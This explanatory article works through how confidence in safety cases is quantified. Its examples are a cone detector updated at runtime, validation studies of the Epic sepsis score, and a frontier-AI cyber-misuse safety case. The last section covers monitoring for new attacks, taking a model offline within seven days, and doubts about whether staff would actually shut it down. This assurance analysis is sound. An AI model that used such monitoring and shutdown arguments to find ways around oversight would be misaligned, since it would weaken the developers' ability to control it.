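With tests only, the wrong labels reduce the permitted misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. In the last row, they cancel the entire gain from the two runtime checks.

The uncertainty of any single image affects the formula's result only through D, the measured share of misses that the runtime check catches, and D needs its own evidence. A wrapper that outputs high uncertainty for many images, but seldom for the ones the component gets wrong, would slow the car without strengthening the argument.

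The component in the example would still not pass. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, its miss rate could be as high as 0.26% at 99.99% confidence, just above the highest limit in the table. Kläs and colleagues use these numbers only to illustrate the method.

Kläs and colleagues would not count every runtime check in this way. For monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, like SMIRK's, engineers can measure the rate of false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar inputs caught, because they have no representative sample of such inputs. Kläs and colleagues recommend these monitors as a last line of defence and leave them out of the calculation. The calculation also omits biased data collection and the similarity of neighbouring images, which the safety case has to address separately.

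Kläs and colleagues expect O to grow over time, as new designs of stop sign appear and street scenes change. A safety case that was right when the car went on sale can therefore become wrong even if nobody has changed the component. This is the main reason to also use operational data to revise belief in the safety case.

### 2,334 cones found, 106 missed

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) revise such a belief while the car drives. Their example is a traffic-cone detector, part of a function that recognises motorway construction sites. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Subjective logic turns these counts into an opinion with belief 2,334 ÷ 2,442 = 0.9558, disbelief 106 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0434 and uncertainty 2 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0008.

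An uncertainty of 0.0008 reflects only the number of cones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add more uncertainty by hand, for example because they know too little about the quality of the test data. They show the wider curve but give no rule for how wide it should be.

Evidence from operation comes from a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold counts against the claim. The idea comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones that give earlier warning. For the cone detector, the indicator is the share of cones within a set distance that the detector misses in one camera frame, and missing half or more is a violation. After every ten frames, the method computes an opinion from the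 number of frames with and without violations and uses it to update the opinion about the detector.

The update first adds the new counts to the old ones, then moves some belief to disbelief if there was a violation. The second step uses an operator from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) that represents the effect of a defeater on a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe the penalty as proportional to the belief that a violation occurred. The simplest reading is that the claim loses a fraction of its belief equal to the belief that a violation occurred.

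Suppose first that all ten frames are clean and that nobody has added any uncertainty. The opinion about the indicator is (10/12, 0, 2/12), so there is no penalty. Belief in the claim becomes

(2,334 + 10) ÷ (2,442 + 10) = 0.9560

which is an increase of 0.0002. Now suppose that one of the ten frames is a violation. The opinion about the indicator is (9/12, 1/12, 2/12), and the claim loses one-twelfth of its belief:

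(2,334 + 9) ÷ (2,442 + 10) × (1 − 1/12) = 0.876

Disbelief rises from 0.043 to 0.123. Without the penalty, belief would have stayed at 0.956. One bad frame has the same effect as discovering that about 195 of the cones in the test had been missed after all.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want this asymmetry because a violation may mean that the claim is false and that somebody should act at once, whereas ten clean frames are weak evidence that it is true. They tried the method in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. In a scene without violations, belief gradually rose. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained because there were too few frames.

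### How much depends on the uncertainty added by hand

The size of the hand-made addition is a judgement, and it strongly affects the result. The table shows the same update applied to three starting opinions, each with the measured ratio of cones found to cones missed.

| Uncertainty at the start | Belief at the start | After a clean window | After a window with one violation | Clean windows needed to recover |
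|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 (nothing added) | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.876 | 443 |
| 0.01 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.866 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.801 | 2 |

If an assessor starts with an uncertainty of 0.1, the violation no longer affects the conclusion after 20 frames, perhaps a second or two of driving, but if the assessor adds no initial uncertainty, this takes more than 4,400 frames. An assessor could defend either choice, and the test results do not favour one over the other.

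The added uncertainty also shrinks for the wrong reason. It represents doubt about the quality of the test data, but every window of ten frames reduces it, even if no one has rechecked those data. In the last row, a single window lowers it from 0.1 to 0.067. This would be reasonable if the new frames were good evidence in themselves, since the old test would then matter less, but it is harder to justify when the frames come from one stretch of road.

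### Belief after 100,000 frames

The penalty causes a bigger problem if the method runs for a long time. As evidence accumulates, each clean window adds less to the belief, but a violation still removes a twelfth of it. Suppose the detector never changes and one frame in 1,000 is a violation. Starting from the original test results, belief would fall to about 0.59 after 10,000 frames and to about 0.11 after 100,000. Adding up the counts instead would bring it to 0.998. Belief eventually approaches zero if violations continue at a steady rate, however rare they are.

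Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up agreement with ordinary Bayesian updating to get a quick response. Their method can therefore work well as an alarm that prompts a fleet operator to investigate or restrict the car. They also suggest that regulators could use periodic summaries of the same record. But a regulator who saw a belief of 0.11 might conclude that the detector was nearly useless, although 99.9% of its frames were free of violations. If old evidence gradually lost its weight, belief would settle at a level that depended on how often violations occurred. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose such discounting, but for indicators that engineers rarely update.

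### What the ten frames can show

Unlike the test, which counted cones, the indicator counts frames. If a frame contains five cones and the detector misses two, the indicator records a success, because fewer than half are missing. A drive made up of such frames would raise belief in the claim even though the detector found only 60% of the cones. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so an hour on a motorway without cones would raise belief in the claim too.

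Neighbouring frames are not independent either. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that the windows are independent, but plan to relax this assumption. It can matter a lot. In the traffic-sign study, the measured error of the combined answer was over 60 times what independence would allow. If a car takes a minute to pass a construction site and records ten frames a second, the method counts 600 successes, though the detector has dealt with only one arrangement of cones in one kind of light.

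In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) recommend adding up evidence only when its sources are independent and averaging it when they are not. They acknowledge that the sources in safety arguments are often not independent, for instance when several measurements use the same data. For the cone detector, engineers could average the evidence from windows at the same construction site and then add up the results across sites. Averaging each new window with the original test would be a bad idea, because a test of 2,440 cones and a window of ten frames would together count as only 1,225 observations, about half as many as the test alone.

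The indicator also requires the actual number of cones, which is known in the simulator but not on a motorway. Engineers could pay people to label a sample of recordings, but that takes too long for an immediate alarm. They could also compare the detector with a second sensor, but it might miss the same cones.

### When low scores count against the argument

A car can count its low-confidence classifications without knowing the right answers, and UL 4600 gives this count as an example of a leading indicator. The component's uncertainty can thus become evidence for the assessor, provided that a rise in the count contradicts something in the safety case.

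Suppose that in tests 5% of frames had low scores, and that the detector missed a cone in 40% of those frames and in 1% of the others. Overall, it missed a cone in about 3% of frames. On the road, 12% of frames have low scores. If the miss rates in the two groups stay the same, the overall miss rate rises to 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 1%, or about 5.7%. This is evidence against a claim that the detector misses a cone in fewer than 4% of frames, even though nobody has identified a missed cone on the road. The argument depends on the measured link between low scores and misses. Without that link, the rise in low scores would still be evidence against the claim that the test data represent the road, but not direct evidence against the claim about misses.

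Some increases in the share of low-scoring frames have harmless explanations. Suppose 2% of frames have low scores by day and 10% by night. If a fleet goes from doing one-fifth of its driving at night to doing half, the overall share rises from 3.6% to 6%, even though neither rate has changed. A safety case with separate figures for day and night then only needs those figures reweighted, though any claim that just a fifth of the driving takes place at night is now false. A software update that rescales the scores can also produce more low ones while the detector finds the same cones.

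The safety case allows for some low scores, so a single one is not evidence against the argument. A thousand low scores caused by one dirty lens amount to one event, so the assessor should count journeys or lenses instead of frames. A rise in the rate of low scores is much stronger evidence against the argument than a low rate is for it, because a detector can give high scores to wrong answers on inputs unlike any it has seen.

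### Estimates for each situation

CUBICS, a method Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, generalizes the comparison of day and night. It keeps a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, as described in the traffic-sign section. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real car without controlling it. When the conditions are uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence among them. For instance, if there is an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

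Assigning results to the wrong conditions distorts performance estimates most where data are scarce. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into other categories. The detector's measured performance changed only moderately for snowy nights, for which they had plenty of data, but even a few misplaced results made it look noticeably better in fog at dawn.

A single failure has a much smaller effect here than in the cone example, because CUBICS only adds up counts. The test images included one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of one-third rather than zero and leaves two-thirds of the belief uncommitted, which shows that more data from foggy nights is needed.

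Simple counting has the opposite weakness to the cone method. As Herd and colleagues acknowledge, old results never lose their weight. If a detector had failed in 2% of 100,000 encounters in one situation and a new camera then raised its failure rate to 6%, CUBICS would still estimate the rate at about 2.4% after 10,000 more encounters.

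## A hospital sepsis score: evidence from one place, use in another

Test results for a component can stop applying when engineers change it or when somebody uses it in a new place. The second happened with a score that hundreds of American hospitals use to look for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses.

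Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Epic's Emily Barey said in an interview (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*) that the model uses 50 variables, including test results, vital signs and medication orders. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher risk of developing sepsis. The score comes without an uncertainty range. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it.

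### The test at Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the score in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

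The usual measure of how well a score ranks patients is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64.

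The score reached Michigan's threshold of 6 in time for only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity (share of cases found) of 33%. The software would have raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 12% of whom had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had responded to every alert, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis arising in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

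Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then find fewer than 33% of cases. Nor could a higher threshold change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

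Epic also said that the score would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That number comes from the study, which counted septic patients whom the score flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. There was one such patient for every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated its own figures. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and it timed the onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals differ in how they bill and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

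### Scores from before and after treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan to find out how much the timing matters. They kept the same model and the same definition of sepsis, and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores that counted | AUC | Cases found | Alerts that were right |
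|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which often builds up in sepsis, counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Because the model's inputs include antibiotics, a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score and then receive an alert about that patient. Scores calculated before clinicians acted ranked patients no better than chance.

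Treatment does not explain the whole fall, because the model also has less information early in a patient's stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Clinicians' orders could explain this extra drop, which is the smaller part of the Epic model's fall.

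Results elsewhere varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), who defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, reported an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of several hospitals in which the model did worse where there was more sepsis and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

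### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents that the news site STAT obtained and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. That definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model, a company spokesperson said in an article copied in the AI Incident Database.

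Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. All four had tuned it on their own records. For each, the researchers found the threshold at which the score caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
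| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUCs are fairly close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for this version. But the same score means something different in each place, even after local tuning. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

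The 60% also excludes patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of cases, so a threshold of 14 found about 42% of all cases. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) varied the definition of sepsis instead of the place. They ran a locally trained second version of the score on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. Its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition used for official quality reports (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the one used for public-health surveillance (3,881 cases).

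The mix of patients also affected the AUC. Two-thirds of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis, so they gave the model many easy comparisons. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. The new version therefore seems much less dependent on treatment, though it may still depend to some degree on what clinicians suspect.

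### Faults in the model and faults in the argument

The first version had faults of its own. Wong and colleagues ran it in the background on the same patients as the second version, with the same definition of sepsis, and its AUC was lower at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. The difference therefore came from the models themselves. The comparison somewhat favours the second version, because Epic had trained it to predict Sepsis-3 and the hospitals had tuned it.

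Poor calibration is also a fault in the component. The Michigan researchers found it in the first version, and the second has it too. At Mass General Brigham, the score, read as a percentage, differed from the observed risk by about five percentage points on average, although only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. Engineers could correct this by rescaling the scores, which would not change their ranking.

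In Kamran and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the model stayed the same, but its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 because the claim being tested changed. The AUC of 0.87 is good evidence that septic patients have higher scores at some time during their stay, but poor evidence that they have higher scores before anybody suspects sepsis. A hospital that relied on it for the latter claim had a fault in its argument.

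The choice of hospitals was another weak step. Epic had developed the first version on 405,000 patient encounters from only three organisations, which it did not name. As with the 480 pictures of 16 construction signs, a large sample from a few sources can give a precise figure for those sources but little information about others. The documents on the model's performance were confidential, so outside researchers could not check how similar those patients were to their own. Epic said its customers had complete transparency, which would help a hospital that bought the software but not an independent reviewer.

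Better calibration at the original hospitals would not have exposed these problems. Suppose 1,000 patients there had a score that meant a 10% risk, and the hospitals later billed exactly 100 of them for sepsis. The score is then perfectly calibrated for that group. Suppose too that clinicians were already treating 200 of the 1,000, including 84 of the 100 with sepsis. Among the 800 untreated patients, 16 had sepsis, or 2%. The score overstates the risk fivefold for the patients whose doctors might learn something from an alert, but a calibration check on all 1,000 would not show this error.

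The check would also miss any errors in the bills and could not show whether a hospital with more cancer patients would get the same results. If Epic's engineers had improved the match between scores and bills, the model would have become better at predicting bills, but not necessarily at predicting sepsis.

### What a hospital can find out before use

A hospital can run the model silently, calculating scores for current patients but hiding them from staff, and then compare the scores with what happened. Dutta and colleagues did this before their hospitals considered using the model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed a silent run at three hospitals near Boston. The run covered 31,951 hospitalisations over 11 weeks, with 1,049 cases of sepsis. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends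 for a first evaluation, the score found 62% of the cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

For sensitivity, the precision of such a trial depends on the number of cases, not the number of patients. If the score finds a share p of n cases, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the Boston hospitals, this gives an interval of 59% to 65%. An interval of five points either way would require about 360 sepsis cases, or about 11,000 hospitalisations at their rate of sepsis. The Boston hospitals could collect these in less than four weeks, but a hospital group one-tenth the size would need about nine months.

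Suppose a smaller hospital has read that the score finds 60% of sepsis cases, and wants to know whether it would find as many there before treatment begins. The hospital runs the model silently for 6,000 hospitalisations, 200 of them with sepsis. The score reaches the threshold before any sign of treatment in 90 of the 200 cases. It also reaches the threshold in 1,000 patients without sepsis. Its sensitivity is 45%, with an interval from 38% to 52%, so the published 60% does not hold at this hospital. Of the 1,090 flagged patients, 90 have sepsis, so staff would have to examine about 12 patients to find one case. If the hospital had stopped after 20 cases and the score had found nine of them, the interval would have run from 23% to 67%, and the hospital could not have ruled out the published figure.

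The hospital also has to decide whether to judge the score once per patient or every hour. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken from only the eight hours before onset for septic patients but from the whole stay for everyone else. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right. Staff who receive repeated alerts would experience something closer to the hourly result.

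None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about the season or the definition of sepsis. The Boston run lasted from August to October, so it included no winter infections. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, a patient counts as septic under Sepsis-3 only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, it therefore cannot count as a case the score missed.

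### A modest score as a prompt

A hospital could accept all these figures and still want the score. If staff treat an alert as a reason to check the patient again, seven false alarms in every eight alerts may be tolerable, provided that the checks take little time and the patient who does have sepsis gets treatment sooner. An AUC, whether high or modest, cannot show whether the alerts help patients. That requires comparing similar patients with and without the alerts.

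MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, made such a comparison in its emergency department by randomly assigning patients to standard care or to care in which staff could also see the warning. Barey told Siwicki that septic patients received antibiotics almost an hour faster, and that the hospital ended the trial early to turn the warnings on for everyone. This is much better evidence for the claim than any of the accuracy figures. But the trial tested the score together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to it, and a hospital without such a team would again be relying on evidence from somewhere else. The second version also ranked patients better at MetroHealth than at the other three systems that Wong and colleagues later studied.

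Comparisons of mortality before and after a hospital introduces alerts are weaker evidence. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts were introduced. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study identified patients by billing codes, and that staff who were more alert to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases. Suppose 100 of 500 septic patients die (20%). If staff then diagnose another 250 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, mortality falls to 13% even if the alerts saved no one.

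A hospital would also need to know how often staff respond. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If Michigan's staff had responded to the same share, the alerts could have helped only about 24 of the 183 patients whom Epic hoped to help. A silent trial can count the patients who might benefit, but measuring how many do requires a live trial. That trial would also have to count the harms that Kamran and colleagues warn of, such as unnecessary antibiotics and attention diverted from septic patients whom the score did not flag.

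## A cyber-misuse safety case: turning doubts about an argument into a number

A hospital can run a sepsis score silently and count the cases it finds. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) often has nothing comparable to count, because the harm may be a kind of cyberattack that nobody has carried out yet. Much of the safety case then rests on judgements about what people and software would do. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such judgements into one probability that the case's main claim is true.

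The claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It comes from a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is not capable enough to help attackers much, even without safeguards. Such an argument suits only fairly weak models. Barrett and colleagues expected that stronger models would need arguments about how developers control them or why people can trust them. The arithmetic for combining doubts would be the same.

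### Probability inside a claim and belief about it

A claim about risk already involves a probability, because risk depends on how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. Confidence in the claim is a second probability. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If 1 in 20 such forecasts was wrong in the past, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in this forecast." The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast.

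A developer can't check safety cases the way a forecaster checks hundreds of old forecasts against the weather, because nobody has a long list of frontier safety cases that turned out right or wrong. Assessors therefore have to build their confidence from the parts of the argument.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes internal from external assessment. In internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, as in "the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000", and the developers argue for it with tests and reliability theory. In external assessment, someone states how strongly they believe a claim, whether or not it contains a number.

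External assessment quantifies assurance uncertainty. Internal assessment concerns the system itself, usually its failure rate or the risk it poses. An internal claim can also be about a component's predictive uncertainty, for example that at least 96% of the outputs the detector scores near 0.97 are right. The assessor must then decide separately how confident to be in that claim.

Developers can put a confidence level inside the claim, for example "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%". Bloomfield and Rushby think an external confidence figure then seems redundant, but the assessor would still have to judge whether the test images were the right ones. In the example of the assurance gap, testers with too few pictures of rain could make this claim when the real rate was 4.6%.

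Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim that is hard to support and a weaker one that is easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the claim and the confidence in it using an equation of the same form as the one for the particle collider.

Suppose the chance of serious cyber harm in a year is at most 20% if the argument is wrong. A developer who is 60% confident that there is no risk can put the overall risk at no more than 0.4 × 20% = 8%. If the same evidence gives 90% confidence that the chance is at most 1%, the limit falls to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the developer can justify a lower limit from the same evidence by making the weaker claim.

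### Seven days to switch off a model

Developers cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on watching for new attacks after release and reacting to them. Barrett and colleagues add invented details to this part. The claim in one branch is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The claim in another is that such an attack would do at most $1 billion of damage in that time, because no new type of attack has done more in the past.

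The seven-day claim rests on three smaller ones. Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection, and the model goes offline within one day of the main claim becoming false. Barrett and colleagues assume confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in these claims, purely for illustration. They then combine them by two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. The first rule multiplies the confidences:

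0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432

The second adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3

Multiplying assumes that the three claims are independent. Adding up the doubts doesn't require this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one claim is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related, so confidence is at least 0.3. The same people and budget may support all three steps, which would make the claims tend to fail together. If their failures overlapped as much as the figures allow, confidence would be 0.6, the same as for the weakest claim. From the three numbers alone, we can therefore conclude only that confidence is between 0.3 and 0.6.

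The argument also has four side conditions, including that the three steps follow each other without delay and that a successful shutdown drill is representative of a real emergency. With assumed confidences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in these conditions, the product falls to 0.17. The doubts now add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is zero.

To reach 95% overall with seven equally certain parts, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each, because dividing the 5% of allowed doubt by seven leaves about 0.7% per part. Multiplying the seven confidences together gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in a claim about whether executives would switch off a profitable model. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. With 100 independent parts at 99.3% each, overall confidence would be about 50%, and reaching 95% would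 require about 99.95% in each part.

A low total can still help developers decide what to work on. One defeater in the fragment is that ordinary new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting it would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85 and the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting another defeater, that staff under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, would raise the total only to 0.20. Under the multiplication rule, the first refutation increases the total by 42% and the second by 13%, whatever the confidence in the other parts, so the comparison is more robust than the total.

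Barrett and colleagues also score each defeater by adding the chance that it is right to the gain in confidence, then dividing the sum by the effort involved. This gives 1.38 for undetected attacks and 0.85 for the shutdown procedure. The gain hardly affects these scores, since it is only 0.08 for the first defeater, compared with 0.75 for the chance that the defeater is right. A team that cares about the gain would have to give it much more weight.

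### Fifty copies of one forecaster

Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the invented estimates with real ones from the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave each one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

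Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, who may have had more recent information. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the template, but not about the three claims in the fragment. It gave seven of the defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 69% that serious attacks stay undisclosed. The standard deviation for each defeater over ten runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

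This shows that the procedure is repeatable, which matters to a reviewer checking a developer's figures, but it is weak evidence that the figures are right. All 50 instances have the same training, and the roles change only their instructions, so anything the model has learned wrongly can affect every answer. From the second round on, each instance also sees the others' answers. The procedure stops once they agree, and steady answers get more weight whether or not they are accurate.

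Suppose that each instance's estimate is typically wrong by 10 points, and that a share ρ of the variance in these errors is common to all 50. The spread of answers within the panel is then about 10 × √(1 − ρ), and the typical error of the panel's average is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ 50)

If the errors are independent, the answers spread by 10 points but their average is wrong by only 1.4. If 80% of the variance is common, the spread shrinks to 4.5 points while the error of the average grows to 9. The second panel would agree more closely, but its average would be six times as far from the truth, so agreement is little reassurance. Barrett and colleagues did not measure ρ, but they found that the panel tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong. Although that result fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.053), it suggests that disagreement may be a useful warning.

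The test also provides little evidence about confidence as high as the fragment needs. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the people on Metaculus did, and a forecaster who avoids extremes will rarely give 99.3%. Even if the panel gave 99.3% every time, 100 questions would be far too few to check that figure, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect less than one error.

Human panels can influence one another too, but their members have different experience to draw on. Some may also stay unconvinced, like three of the twelve experts who judged a safety function. Barrett and colleagues expect people to make these estimates for now, perhaps with help from language models.

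### Why Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby described the two rules but wrote that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommended using the calculations to compare arguments. They also noted that an argument's structure does not affect either result. Multiplication, for example, gives the product of all the figures at the bottom of the argument, however the developers arrange the steps above them.

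Removing part of the argument can even increase confidence. If the developers delete the detection branch from the cyber fragment, the product rises from 0.17 to 0.36, although a developer who cannot detect an attack has no reason to switch the model off. Bloomfield and Rushby answered that the shortened argument would no longer prove its claim, so the developers would have to repair it and the assessors judge the repaired version. The rules still put careful developers at a disadvantage, as Barrett and colleagues observe, because dividing one rough step into several well-supported ones adds more doubts to the calculation.

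In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to the paper saying that they no longer recommended either rule for general use. Their December 2025 report describes the replacement.

### How the subclaims support the claim

The new method starts from all the ways a claim could be false and estimates how much of that doubt each subclaim removes. The amount depends on how the subclaims are related, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe four main cases.

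Subclaims are diverse if they address the same doubts by different means. Doubt remains only where all of them fail, so the assessor multiplies the doubts instead of the confidences. Barrett and colleagues mention that new attacks can be detected by monitoring chat groups on the dark web and by sharing information between companies' security centres. Suppose each method gives 60% confidence in detection and they fail independently. The remaining doubt is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so confidence in detection is 84%. The product for the three steps rises from 0.432 to 0.605. Multiplying the confidences would have treated the second method as another step that had to succeed, and the product would have fallen to 0.259.

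The new method can still lower confidence when evidence is added. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%. The assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are diverse enough, and multiplying by this figure gives 89.5%, less than testing gives alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the side condition is doubtful. But multiplying treats confidence in the claim as zero if the methods overlap, when testing would still provide 95%. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

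Subclaims are partitioned if each covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one operating condition. The assessor takes an average, weighted by how much of the risk belongs to each part. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

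If we are 99% confident that the three parts cover everything without overlapping, the result is 89.6%. The old product rule gives about 68% for the same three subclaims.

The 90.5% is the chance that the system is safe in one hazardous situation, picked according to the weights. The chance that all three subclaims are true is at most 80%, the confidence in the weakest, and could be as low as 65%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they have moved a long way from ordinary probabilistic logic, in which every subclaim has to be true. An average may suit a product that meets many small hazards, but it suits cyber misuse less well if a determined attacker can look for the one route that the developers failed to close.

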